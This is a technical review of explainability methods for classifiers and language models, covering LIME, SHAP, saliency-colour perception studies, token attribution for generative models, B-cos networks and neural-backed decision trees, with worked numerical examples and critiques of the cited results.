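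This seems right, but nobody has counted the reversals. In an earlier experiment on images (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021, *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*), about 3,200 workers identified animals and dishes while the screen gradually revealed the most important pixels. Each trial ended as soon as the worker chose the right answer, so the experiment could not have recorded a Flip.

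The image experiment showed the same kind of conflict between people and deletion tests. Grad-CAM was clearly the best method for people. Its heat maps reveal connected regions instead of scattered dots, so people could recognise an animal early. In a test that removed the top-ranked pixels and measured the classifier's loss of accuracy, Grad-CAM came last of five on the dishes, behind random pixels, and fourth on the animals. When the test kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others, Grad-CAM came first on both.

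### Why "not" has no fixed weight

More pixels of a cat usually add to the evidence for a cat, but another word can reverse the meaning of the words already visible. Suppose a classifier gives these scores, where positive numbers favour a positive review:

| Phrase | Score | Phrase with "not" | Score | Effect of adding "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | not good | −2 | −4 |
| bad | −2 | not bad | +1 | +3 |

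Suppose that a classifier scores "good" at +2, "not good" at −2, "bad" at −2 and "not bad" at +1. Adding "not" lowers the score of "good" by 4 but raises the score of "bad" by 3, so no single weight for "not" fits both phrases. If a review calls the acting "not good" and the music "not bad", and the scores of the two phrases simply add up, the total is −2 + 1 = −1. Without either "not", it would be 2 − 2 = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues' version of LIME records only whether a word is present, so it gives both occurrences of "not" the same weight. A weight of −1 would correctly show that removing both raises the score by 1, but it would also suggest that "not" is a mildly negative word, which is wrong for both phrases.

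Scoring each occurrence separately solves only part of the problem. Suppose the text is "not good", and LIME makes four copies that score 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", +2 for "good" and −2 for "not good". If all four count equally, the best fit gives "not" a weight of −2 and "good" a weight of 0. This makes "good" look irrelevant, although removing it would change the score from −2 to 0. The fitted model is also wrong by one point on every copy, because no pair of weights can reproduce all four scores.

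Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation when the classifier's behaviour is this far from a simple sum, even for texts close to the original. They suggest reporting how well the weights fit the classifier's predictions on the altered copies. In this example, a reader who saw the poor fit would know not to trust the weights, but would not learn that "not" reverses "good".

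The scores are easy to describe if pairs of words can have their own scores: +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", −4 for "not" together with "good", and +3 for "not" together with "bad". A heat map with one colour per word cannot show the last two scores. People often connect the words themselves when they can see the whole sentence, but in the crowd study they might see "not" and "good" with several dots in between and have to guess whether "not" applied to "good".

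### Colours that people misread

Most displays keep the full text visible and colour its words, which lets readers see the context. But the context can also change how strong a colour looks. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with randomly assigned colour strengths. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. If people judged importance by colour alone, nothing else about the word should affect their ratings.

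People rated short words as less important than longer words of the same colour, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Replacing the colours with bars removed this effect. People also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with strong sentiment. The effect of sentiment is more troubling, because it suggests that people partly rated how important the word would have been to them. When Schuff and colleagues adjusted the colours to cancel the biases they had measured, ratings drifted less over the course of the experiment.

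Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, then tested whether the colour of one word affects the rating of the next. In their example, the reader rates "York" in a sentence that mentions a company in New York. They collected ratings from 100 workers for 150 Wikipedia sentences. The workers believed the model was checking facts. For 64 of the workers the colours were random, and for the other 36 they came from SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values.

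With random colours, readers tended to rate a moderately coloured "York" as more important when "New" was strongly coloured. When neighbouring words did not form a phrase, a strongly coloured word made its neighbour seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues compare this with findings in psychology that people tend to blend the parts of something when they look at the whole, and to contrast them when they look at details.

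With SHAP colours, neighbouring words again affected the ratings, but within phrases the effect now came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. They present the study as proof that the bias exists, not as a measurement that applies everywhere. In the random-colour experiment, a word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor of its rating, so readers were using the explanation. The bias matters most when someone compares two words with similar colours, or when the display splits an important phrase into separate words.

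### Letting people choose the units

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, complain that existing methods still either mark scattered tokens or give many tokens a low score. One response is to score longer pieces of text. Some programs build a hierarchy of phrases automatically, but *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how to divide a text into words, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. The program then removes different combinations of these pieces to estimate how much each contributes to a language model's answer.

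In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether a restaurant that served only steak tartare would suit a customer who did not want to eat raw meat. The model correctly advised against it. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the two relevant ones but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user then split out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which got high scores.

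The program measures fidelity by removing or restoring pieces in order of importance and testing how the answer changes. Fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96, probably in part because the pieces were smaller, so the test could remove the decisive words without the rest of the sentence. The increase doesn't show that the user's phrases were better than other phrases of the same length.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people make explanations with the tool, then asked four machine-learning experts to compare them with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts found the human-made version most helpful in 64 per cent of comparisons. This is a small study of preferences, so it mainly shows that the explanations seem plausible. People without machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those with experience.

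In the earlier example, a user who grouped "not good" would get the correct score of −2 for the phrase. But the user must already suspect that the words belong together, and a phrase chosen to fit that suspicion may hide a different pattern. The fidelity measure reduces this risk somewhat, since a grouping that misses the important words should have low fidelity.

No grouping will help much when the reason for a label is spread over the whole text. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common with fake product reviews, which use much the same vocabulary as genuine ones. The people they interviewed judged reviews by qualities such as personal detail, coherence and the writer's apparent motive. Naveed and colleagues had a language model write explanations in those terms and compared them with highlighted words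 in a study of 166 people. Participants rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction and support for decisions, but also on persuasiveness and trust. Those ratings measure plausibility, so they don't show that the explanations described the classifier's reasons.

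## Token scores for generative language models

BERT classifiers produce one score per label. A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts the next token of a text, so it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A user has to write a prompt to make such a model classify a film review. Huang and Chan told their models to act as a sentiment classifier and answer only "Positive" or "Negative", then added the review. The score for the label word as the next token replaces the class score, and a program can compute the gradient of this score or measure how it changes when words are missing.

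### Explaining the score of a label word

To explain why a model chose one label over another, it's better to use the difference between the two label words' logits than the probability of one of them, which also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.60, "Negative" 0.30 and all other tokens 0.10. Deleting one word of the review changes these to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, because the model is now more likely to start a full sentence. A score based on the probability of "Positive" would credit the deleted word with 0.20 toward the positive label. But "Positive" is still twice as likely as "Negative", so the difference between their logits hasn't changed.

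The prompt also contains tokens outside the review. The instruction names both labels, and without it the model would probably not answer with either word, so a faithful method may give the instruction very high scores. Those scores don't help someone who wants to know which words in the review affected the answer. A report of token scores should state which parts of the prompt the method could change.

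These models are also much larger than BERT, so every extra run takes a lot of computation. Huang and Chan timed several methods on IMDB reviews with a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion parameters. Gradient times input took 0.6 seconds per review, integrated gradients with 16 points took 6.5 seconds, and a method that blanks the model's representation of each token in turn took 45 seconds. The blanking method would take about 25 hours for 2,000 reviews.

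Gradients are not available for closed models that return only text. For such models, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score whole sentences of the prompt in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. Their version of LIME needs 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences. They also use 20,000 queries to train a small network that estimates which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of the output. Once trained, the network needs no further queries, so beyond 20 prompts it takes fewer queries in total than LIME. They call its scores observational, because the network learns from prompts and outputs that occurred together and does not measure what the language model would do without a particular sentence.

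### Deletion tests that keep the same number of words

Some deletion tests for generative models favour methods that give every word a high score. In a test by Zhao and Shan, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. Higher scores therefore keep more of the text, which tends to bring the output closer to the original. When Huang and Chan ran this test on IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

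The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, called the target share. It raises all of a method's scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that their average equals the target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.325. If the target is 0.5, a power of one half gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking of the words stays the same.

The test then measures how much the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary change, compared with the change when every word is blanked:

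sufficiency = 1 − (change when the chosen words stay / change when all words are blanked)

comprehensiveness = change when the chosen words go / change when all words are blanked

Higher is better for both, and negative sufficiency counts as zero. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 target shares between 5 and 95 per cent, with 15 random draws for each, and averaged over the shares. They used two collections of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions about passages, and two free-writing tasks. The table shows the averages for the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies gradients by the values that attention passes on and by a softened version of the attention weights.

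| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradients | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

All the methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, with only small differences between them. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM is barely ahead of raw attention, and two well-known gradient methods do worse than random scores.

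The results for the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, are similar. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both, but on one of them its lead came entirely from the collection of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times as high as in the other collections. Without the yes-or-no questions, its average falls from 0.92 to 0.55, slightly behind attention at 0.57. Huang and Chan also used these same tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, separately for each model and collection, which gives it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

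On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models needed the extra context or the methods had ranked the top words badly. Either way, the scores were least informative for small selections, which is a problem for displays that highlight five or ten words.

### When the model writes before it answers

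A generative model may write several sentences of reasoning before it gives a label. The usual methods then score each prompt token by its direct effect on the answer and ignore its indirect effect through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method, CAGE, to include those indirect effects.

CAGE uses an ordinary scoring method to measure how much the prompt and the earlier generated text influence each generated token or sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. It then passes influence back through the earlier generated pieces until all of it reaches the prompt.

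Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one step of reasoning before its answer. The step gets 0.8 of its influence from A and 0.2 from B. The answer gets 0.1 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.6 from the step. An ordinary method reports 0.1 and 0.3, so B looks three times as important as A. CAGE gives a different result:

A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. In the Facts dataset, the model has to repeat some of the claims in a list. MorehopQA has questions that require several steps, and Math has word problems with irrelevant sentences added. The deletion tests removed prompt sentences from most to least important and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell.

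CAGE beat the ordinary version in every deletion test. On MorehopQA and Facts, it improved the 8-billion-parameter models' deletion scores by 11 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent. On Math, it improved the four models' scores by 16 per cent on average and by up to 37 per cent. Some gains were tiny, such as from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts, but their consistency across models and scoring methods suggests that the indirect effects are real.

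The paper's headline average gain of 40 per cent comes from a different measure on the math problems, the share of relevant sentences that score between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE did better on this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons. The measure rests on the assumption that all relevant sentences should matter about equally, so it favours a method that spreads its scores more evenly. Even after some of the largest gains, fewer than half of the relevant sentences were within that range.

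Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. Because it discards negative scores, it cannot show that a sentence counted against an answer. It also assumes that influence passes through each step in fixed proportions. If the model answers with a single label word and no reasoning, there are no intermediate steps, so CAGE gives the same ranking as the method it builds on.

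### SHAP and what models say about themselves

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods for scoring inputs, is based on Shapley values from game theory. To score a word, a program adds the words of a text one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much adding that word changes the class score. Suppose again that the empty text scores 0, "not" alone 0, "good" alone 2, and "not good" −2.

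| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | −2 |
| "good" first | −4 | +2 |
| Average | −2 | 0 |

The averages always add up to the difference between the full and the empty text, here −2. But "good" gets a score of zero, as it did with LIME.

Ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so practical programs sample a few of the orders. They also replace the missing inputs, usually with values from other examples.

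AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP values with models' own statements about which features matter in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They gave financial records, written as lists of names and values, to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for the probability of bankruptcy, loan repayment or the expiry of a professional licence. With four random feature orders and five stand-in examples, SHAP took about 440 model calls per loan application. They tested 250 records from each dataset, so the loan dataset took about 110,000 calls per model.

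AlMarri and colleagues asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answers with the SHAP values, counting a feature as positive if higher values tended to raise the prediction. Average agreement ranged from 25 per cent for Qwen 2.5 to 50 per cent for Gemma 2, and from 29 to 57 per cent when the prompt also asked for a brief reason. Random answers would agree about a third of the time.

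These results are a good reason to check a model's account of its features before accepting it. However, the prompt asked about a named feature's impact on the task in general and didn't mention the model's own predictions. A model could correctly describe how a feature affects bankruptcy and still use it differently when predicting. Each model also had only 47 features to judge, and two of the four models ranked licence expiries worse than chance, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to describe.

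Rezaee and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to score how much each sentence in a prompt influenced a particular output. They gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measured how much better the selected sentences preserved the meaning of the original output. Gemma 2's scores for its own outputs produced the largest gap of the methods that needed only text, 0.289 compared with 0.250 for LIME. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 0.066 with the model's own scores and 0.131 with LIME. On a second measure, based on similarity of wording and meaning, both models' own scores produced negative gaps, meaning the remaining sentences did better than the selected ones.

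### Knowing that a feature matters but not which way

A score can correctly show how much something matters but link it to the wrong label. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests these two aspects separately on features inside GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something people can recognise.

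The experiment trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. It then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" (the first minus the second) changed. The table gives the rank correlation of the scores with the size of the change (importance) and with the signed change (direction).

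| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences gave some information about which features had large effects, but none about the direction of those effects that was distinguishable from chance. The classifier's weights showed the opposite pattern. In another test, which removed active features one sentence at a time, SHAP scores calculated for each sentence predicted direction better than the averages did (for the linear classifier, 0.144 against −0.311).

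Agreement between methods was a poor guide to accuracy. For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than they did with the measured effects. A developer who gets similar highlights from three methods therefore shouldn't treat them as three independent confirmations.

However, SHAP explained the added classifier's predictions, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's output. A feature can help a classifier predict sentiment without affecting GPT-2's preference for "wonderful", so the low correlations may be partly due to the classifier. They also come from one small model, one layer and one task.

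In the tests with known causes, SHAP distinguished changed features from unrelated ones fairly well when a clause expressing sentiment was added to a sentence, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When a sentence's only sentiment word was deleted, the score was 0.520. The paper suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also have contributed to the difference, since the scores describe only the last token and the added clause was at the end of the sentence.

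### Building the explanation into the model

Instead of looking for a better way to explain a finished model, some researchers change the model so that its computation is easier to divide among the words. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted a design from image networks. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant called a bias. A B-cos unit has no bias and reduces its output when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

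output = length of the input × (cosine of the angle between input and weights)^B

When the cosine is negative, the output is negative too. For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as this input and give an output of 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input. With B = 1 their output is 3, as in an ordinary unit without a bias, but with B = 2 it is 1.8. Training therefore favours weights that closely match useful patterns.

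For any one text, the whole network is then equivalent to multiplying the embeddings by a single set of weights. A word's score is its embedding times the matching weights, and the word scores add up exactly to the class score. An ordinary network also has biases, which contribute to the class score but don't belong to any word. However, the weights depend on the text, so deleting "not" can change the weights for "good". The word scores therefore may not predict how an edit will change the class score, even though they add up exactly to the current one.

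Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models, and trained them on news topics, IMDB reviews and posts labelled for hate speech. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 94.1 to 91.0 per cent, which means about 50 per cent more errors. They report a loss of about 1 point on the other two collections, although a later comparison in their paper shows a fall from 80.8 to 78.6 per cent for hate speech.

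The deletion scores improved considerably. Comprehensiveness, on a scale of 100, rose from 52 to 64 on news, from 58 to 74 on IMDB and from 45 to 60 on hate speech, compared with the best method on an ordinary BERT. However, the models differed as well as the explanations, and a model that relies on fewer words will change its output more when those words are deleted. Applying the same formula to an ordinary BERT gave 45 on hate speech, no better than the best existing method, so most of the gain there came from changing the model.

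Another test deleted nothing. It joined texts from different classes and checked whether the scores for each class fell on the text from that class. B-cos did best on news and hate speech, but on IMDB it was slightly behind Shapley values on an ordinary BERT (70.4 against 71.3). Five annotators also rated the B-cos highlights as easier to understand and closer to their own judgement, which is evidence that the highlights are plausible.

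The B-cos design can make a classifier rely more on shortcuts. Of the test posts that contained the word "black", 49 per cent were labelled hateful in the data. An ordinary BERT labelled 53 per cent of them hateful, a B-cos version with B = 1.5 labelled 57 per cent, and one with B = 2.5 labelled 74 per cent. Clearer highlights may help a developer notice this fault, but Wang and colleagues left finding and reducing bias with B-cos models to later work.

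They also converted two small generative models, GPT-2 Small and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. After further training, both predicted text about as well as before, and their word scores matched the known evidence better in tests of grammar and of identifying who receives an object. These first results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works on much larger models or on prompted classification.

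### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, start from two conditions that an explanation must meet to count as faithful. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effect of an edit to within a stated tolerance:

|actual change in the score − change predicted by the explanation| ≤ tolerance

The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered edits of that kind. Gradients generally fail the first condition because they describe only the effects of tiny changes. SHAP fails the second when it replaces missing words with a placeholder unfamiliar to the model. B-cos models do not guarantee that either condition is met.

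Both conditions apply only to a stated set of edits. Suppose that masking "wonderful" or "happy" alone lowers the positive score by 0.2, but masking both lowers it by 2.0. An explanation that gives each word a score of 0.2 correctly predicts the effect of masking either one. For masking both, it predicts a drop of 0.4, which is 1.6 too small. The explanation is therefore faithful if the edits mask one word at a time, but not if they mask both together.

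Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, to meet these conditions. Training masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them, so it learns to treat a mask as a missing word. A prompt token's score is the drop in the output token's logit when a mask replaces the prompt token. For single tokens, the score therefore matches the effect of masking by definition. Predictions about masking several tokens at once still need testing.

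The model also has a layer of about 33,000 named concepts just before its output. The logit of each output token is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that belongs to no concept. If one concept adds 0.8, setting it to zero lowers the logit by exactly 0.8. The sum covers only the last step of the computation, and a concept's name may not describe everything the concept contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. A reader would then misunderstand what had influenced the output, even though the concept's contribution was calculated correctly.

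The concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

People may not understand the scores, and the scores may not reveal a shortcut in a review classifier, even though they take little compute and the arithmetic is exact. Checking this would require tests with readers and classifiers with planted shortcuts. The guarantees also depend on how the model was trained, so they don't extend to models already in use.

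## Decision trees and hierarchies built from a trained network

Word scores and heat maps show which parts of an input mattered, but not the steps between the input and the label. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, illustrate this with two photographs of water birds. A network labelled one bird an eared grebe and the other a horned grebe, and one of the labels was wrong. Grad-CAM produced almost identical heat maps for the two photographs, both highlighting the bird.

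A decision tree shows intermediate decisions, such as animal, then mammal, then dog, and a reader can check each one. If a network gets a dog's breed wrong, a tree can show whether there was already uncertainty between animals and vehicles or only between breeds. A heat map that highlights the dog doesn't distinguish these cases. But for the mislabelled grebe, a tree would probably show only that the network narrowed the choice to two grebes and then picked the wrong one, not which feature of the bird determined that choice.

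*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes between analysing a finished network and building a tree into the model so that the tree makes the decisions. A tree that only imitates a network has to be checked against the network. A tree that makes the decisions can still mislead people if a branch's label doesn't describe what the branch computes.

### A tree made from the last layer

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, describe a way to turn an image classifier into a tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. The method keeps the network up to its final list of numbers for the image and reorganises the last layer, which multiplies that list by each class's weights, in four steps:

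1. Rescale each class's weights to the same length and repeatedly merge the two most similar classes or groups, until all the classes form one hierarchy.
2. Give each inner node the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
3. At each branching, multiply the image's list by the weights of each branch, and turn the resulting scores into probabilities with the usual formula.
4. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each class, and choose the class with the highest product.

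Here is a made-up network with four classes, in which the list for one image is (0.025, 0.5).

| Class | Weights | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1) | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Dog | (4, −1) | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Car | (−4, 3) | −0.1 + 1.5 = 1.4 |
| Lorry | (−4, −3) | −0.1 − 1.5 = −1.6 |

The weights for cat and dog are similar, and so are those for car and lorry, so the hierarchy groups each pair under its own inner node below the root. These two nodes have weights (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and people would naturally name them "animal" and "vehicle". The image scores 0.1 for animal and −0.1 for vehicle, which gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Within the animals, the probabilities are 0.73 for cat and 0.27 for dog, and within the vehicles they are 0.95 for car and 0.05 for lorry.

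cat: 0.55 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40

dog: 0.55 × 0.27 ≈ 0.15

car: 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

lorry: 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

A traditional decision tree takes the more likely branch at every step, so it would go to "animal" and end at "cat". The neural-backed tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and chooses "car", because the near-certain choice between car and lorry outweighs the almost even choice at the root. Wan and colleagues tried both rules with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Taking the more likely branch gave 74.3 per cent accuracy, and multiplying along the paths gave 77.1 per cent.

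The example also shows that an inner node measures something other than its name suggests. The vehicle score is the average of the car and lorry scores, (1.4 − 1.6) / 2 = −0.1. The image resembled a car but was very unlike a lorry, so the lorry's low score pulled the average down. The original last layer would have given the two vehicles a combined probability of 0.63. The tree's 55 per cent for "animal" comes from this averaging and is not evidence of fur or legs in the picture.

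Wan and colleagues train the network further to make such cases rarer. They add a tree loss, a penalty that grows as the path probability of the correct class falls:

tree loss = −ln(path probability of the correct class)

If the correct class is car, the loss is −ln(0.45) − ln(0.95) ≈ 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. Nearly all of it comes from the root, so training mainly pushes the network to separate vehicles from animals. The weight of this loss starts at zero and increases during training, because the hierarchy depends on the class weights, which are not meaningful early on.

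### Accuracy, and what people did with the trees

The table gives accuracy in per cent with ResNet-18. TinyImageNet is a collection with 200 classes.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Neural-backed tree | 77.1 | 64.2 |
| Neural-backed tree without the tree loss | 61.9 | 45.5 |
| Traditional tree on the network's features | 64.5 | 52.1 |
| Network trained with the tree loss, ordinary last layer | 77.0 | 66.6 |

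The tree is as accurate as the ordinary network, which earlier trees had not been on datasets of this size. However, the last row suggests that the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the extra training. On TinyImageNet, the tree is more than 2 points behind a network with the same training and an ordinary last layer. On the full ImageNet, a tree built on the stronger EfficientNet reached 76.6 per cent, against 77.2 for the network alone. Wan and colleagues report a 15-point lead over the best rival tree on ImageNet, but much of it comes from EfficientNet. Their tree built on ResNet-18 reached 61.3 per cent, the same as the rival, which used an older network.

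They also ran three surveys with trees for CIFAR-10, an image collection with only ten classes. In one survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified. They picked correctly in 237 of 600 answers when shown the tree's decisions, and in 87 when shown saliency maps and class probabilities. People guessing at random would have been right about 200 times, so the tree was only moderately better than guessing, although Wan and colleagues describe it as nearly three times better than the saliency maps. The saliency maps were much worse than guessing, presumably because they made wrong labels look reasonable.

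The display left out the tree's final decision, so people could not see the roughly 37 per cent of the tree's mistakes that happened there. Assuming they guessed in those cases, they found about 43 per cent of the other mistakes.

The other two surveys measured trust. In one, people classified images so blurred that they got only 27 per cent right without help. They then saw the tree's answer with its decisions, and an ordinary network's answer with a saliency map. The two always disagreed, and each was right 30 per cent of the time. People's accuracy rose to 42.5 per cent, and they sided with the tree in 52 per cent of answers and with the network in 28 per cent. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the tree was no more reliable than the network, so the extra trust was not justified.

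In the last survey, 65.9 per cent of the 374 people who had a preference trusted the tree's explanation more than a Grad-CAM map. The share rose to 73.5 per cent for images that both models had misclassified.

### Does the "animal" branch respond to animals?

The names of the inner nodes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. The program names each node after the most specific concept that covers all the classes below it, so the parent of cat and dog becomes "mammal". The name depends only on the class names, but the network could be separating those classes by something else, such as the background.

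Wan and colleagues therefore tested the names on classes the network had never seen. A node meant to separate animals from vehicles, for example, should send elephants to the animal side. They counted how many such images took the expected branch. For an accurate network trained on CIFAR-10, the figure for the animal and vehicle node was 80 to 95 per cent. With ResNet-18 and a larger set of unseen classes, it was 75 per cent, and the figure for a node separating carnivores from ungulates (hoofed animals) was 68 per cent. Another node had the names "placental" and "vertebrate", which overlap because placental mammals are vertebrates. It sent 55 per cent of images the expected way, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

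In one exception, the network sent 88 per cent of photographs of seashores to a node that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles in blue surroundings, and it labelled most seashores as ships. The photographs contained no vehicles, so the "vehicle" branch evidently responds partly to water. In another, the network sent 90 per cent of teddy bears to the animal branch. In larger trees, Wan and colleagues found nodes that seemed to group classes by shape or background, such as cylindrical objects, and WordNet has no suitable nouns for these. On ImageNet, they could name only some of the nodes.

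This test is the best part of the work for anyone who wants to rely on a tree, because it can show that a name is wrong. But it checks only which way images go. The features that determine this come from the network below the tree, and the tree doesn't explain that network.

### Two labels make one split

A hierarchy built from class weights has one fewer split than it has classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999 splits, and a news classifier with five topics gives four. A film-review classifier with the labels positive and negative gives only one, with a label at the end of each branch. The tree turns the two labels' scores into probabilities exactly as the original classifier does. For the review with scores of 1.7 and −0.5, the tree would therefore show only a probability of 0.90 for positive, which the user already had from the classifier.

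A tree over labels explains only a little more when there are more labels. For example, a tree over news topics might show that the classifier narrowed an article to business or technology before it chose business. That would help a developer see which topics the classifier confuses, but it wouldn't show what in the article led to the final label.

A tree that explains a sentiment label has to branch on properties of the text, such as whether the reviewer praises the acting. In trees for images, a node can be a characteristic patch of a picture, such as a bird's beak. For text, Cao, Han and Chung (2024) argue in *PEACH* that using a single word as a node is risky because its meaning depends on the context. Their example is "party", which could refer to politics or to entertainment.

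### Branching on embeddings and naming the branches with words

PEACH branches on the numbers in a network's embeddings and adds words afterwards. Cao and colleagues first train BERT or a similar model on the classification task. For every document, they take the 768 numbers in the final vector of BERT's special classification token. They then look for numbers that rise and fall together across the documents, put them in groups, and replace each group with its average. This usually leaves between 10 and 100 features. (They also tried a small convolutional network for this step.)

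A standard algorithm then builds a decision tree on these features. At each node, it picks the test that best separates the labels, for example whether feature 12 is above 0.2. One measure of separation is information gain, the drop in entropy after the test. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are. Suppose 50 positive and 50 negative reviews reach a node. Their entropy is 1, the maximum for two labels. If a test sends 45 positive and 5 negative reviews one way and the rest the other, each side has an entropy of about 0.47, so the gain is about 0.53.

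Cao and colleagues tested PEACH on nine collections, and the table shows six of them. The last column gives the number of rules in the best single tree, and the other figures are accuracies. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, and Ohsumed contains medical abstracts sorted by disease.

| Collection | Labels | BERT | PEACH on BERT | RoBERTa | PEACH on RoBERTa | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
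| SST-2 | 2 | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 38 |
| IMDB | 2 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 702 |
| BBC News | 5 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.947 | 7 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.968 | 92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 119 |
| Ohsumed | 23 | 0.658 | 0.649 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 616 |

PEACH is usually about as accurate as the network it starts from, but many of its best results come from random forests, in which several trees vote. Cao and colleagues recommend single trees for explanations because forests have too many rules to display. The best single tree for IMDB scored 0.884, slightly below the forest, but it has 702 rules, too many for most people to read. The BBC News tree is a much better example, with seven rules and no loss of accuracy.

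If a PEACH tree replaces BERT's last layer, the tree's tests become the classifier's final steps. If BERT stays in use and the tree is shown to users as an explanation, the tree is an imitation and should be checked for fidelity to BERT. On TREC, BERT labelled 87.0 per cent of the 500 test questions correctly and the tree 97.8 per cent, so they must have disagreed on at least 54 questions. Cao and colleagues compare accuracies, but even a tree with similar accuracy to BERT's could be a poor imitation of it.

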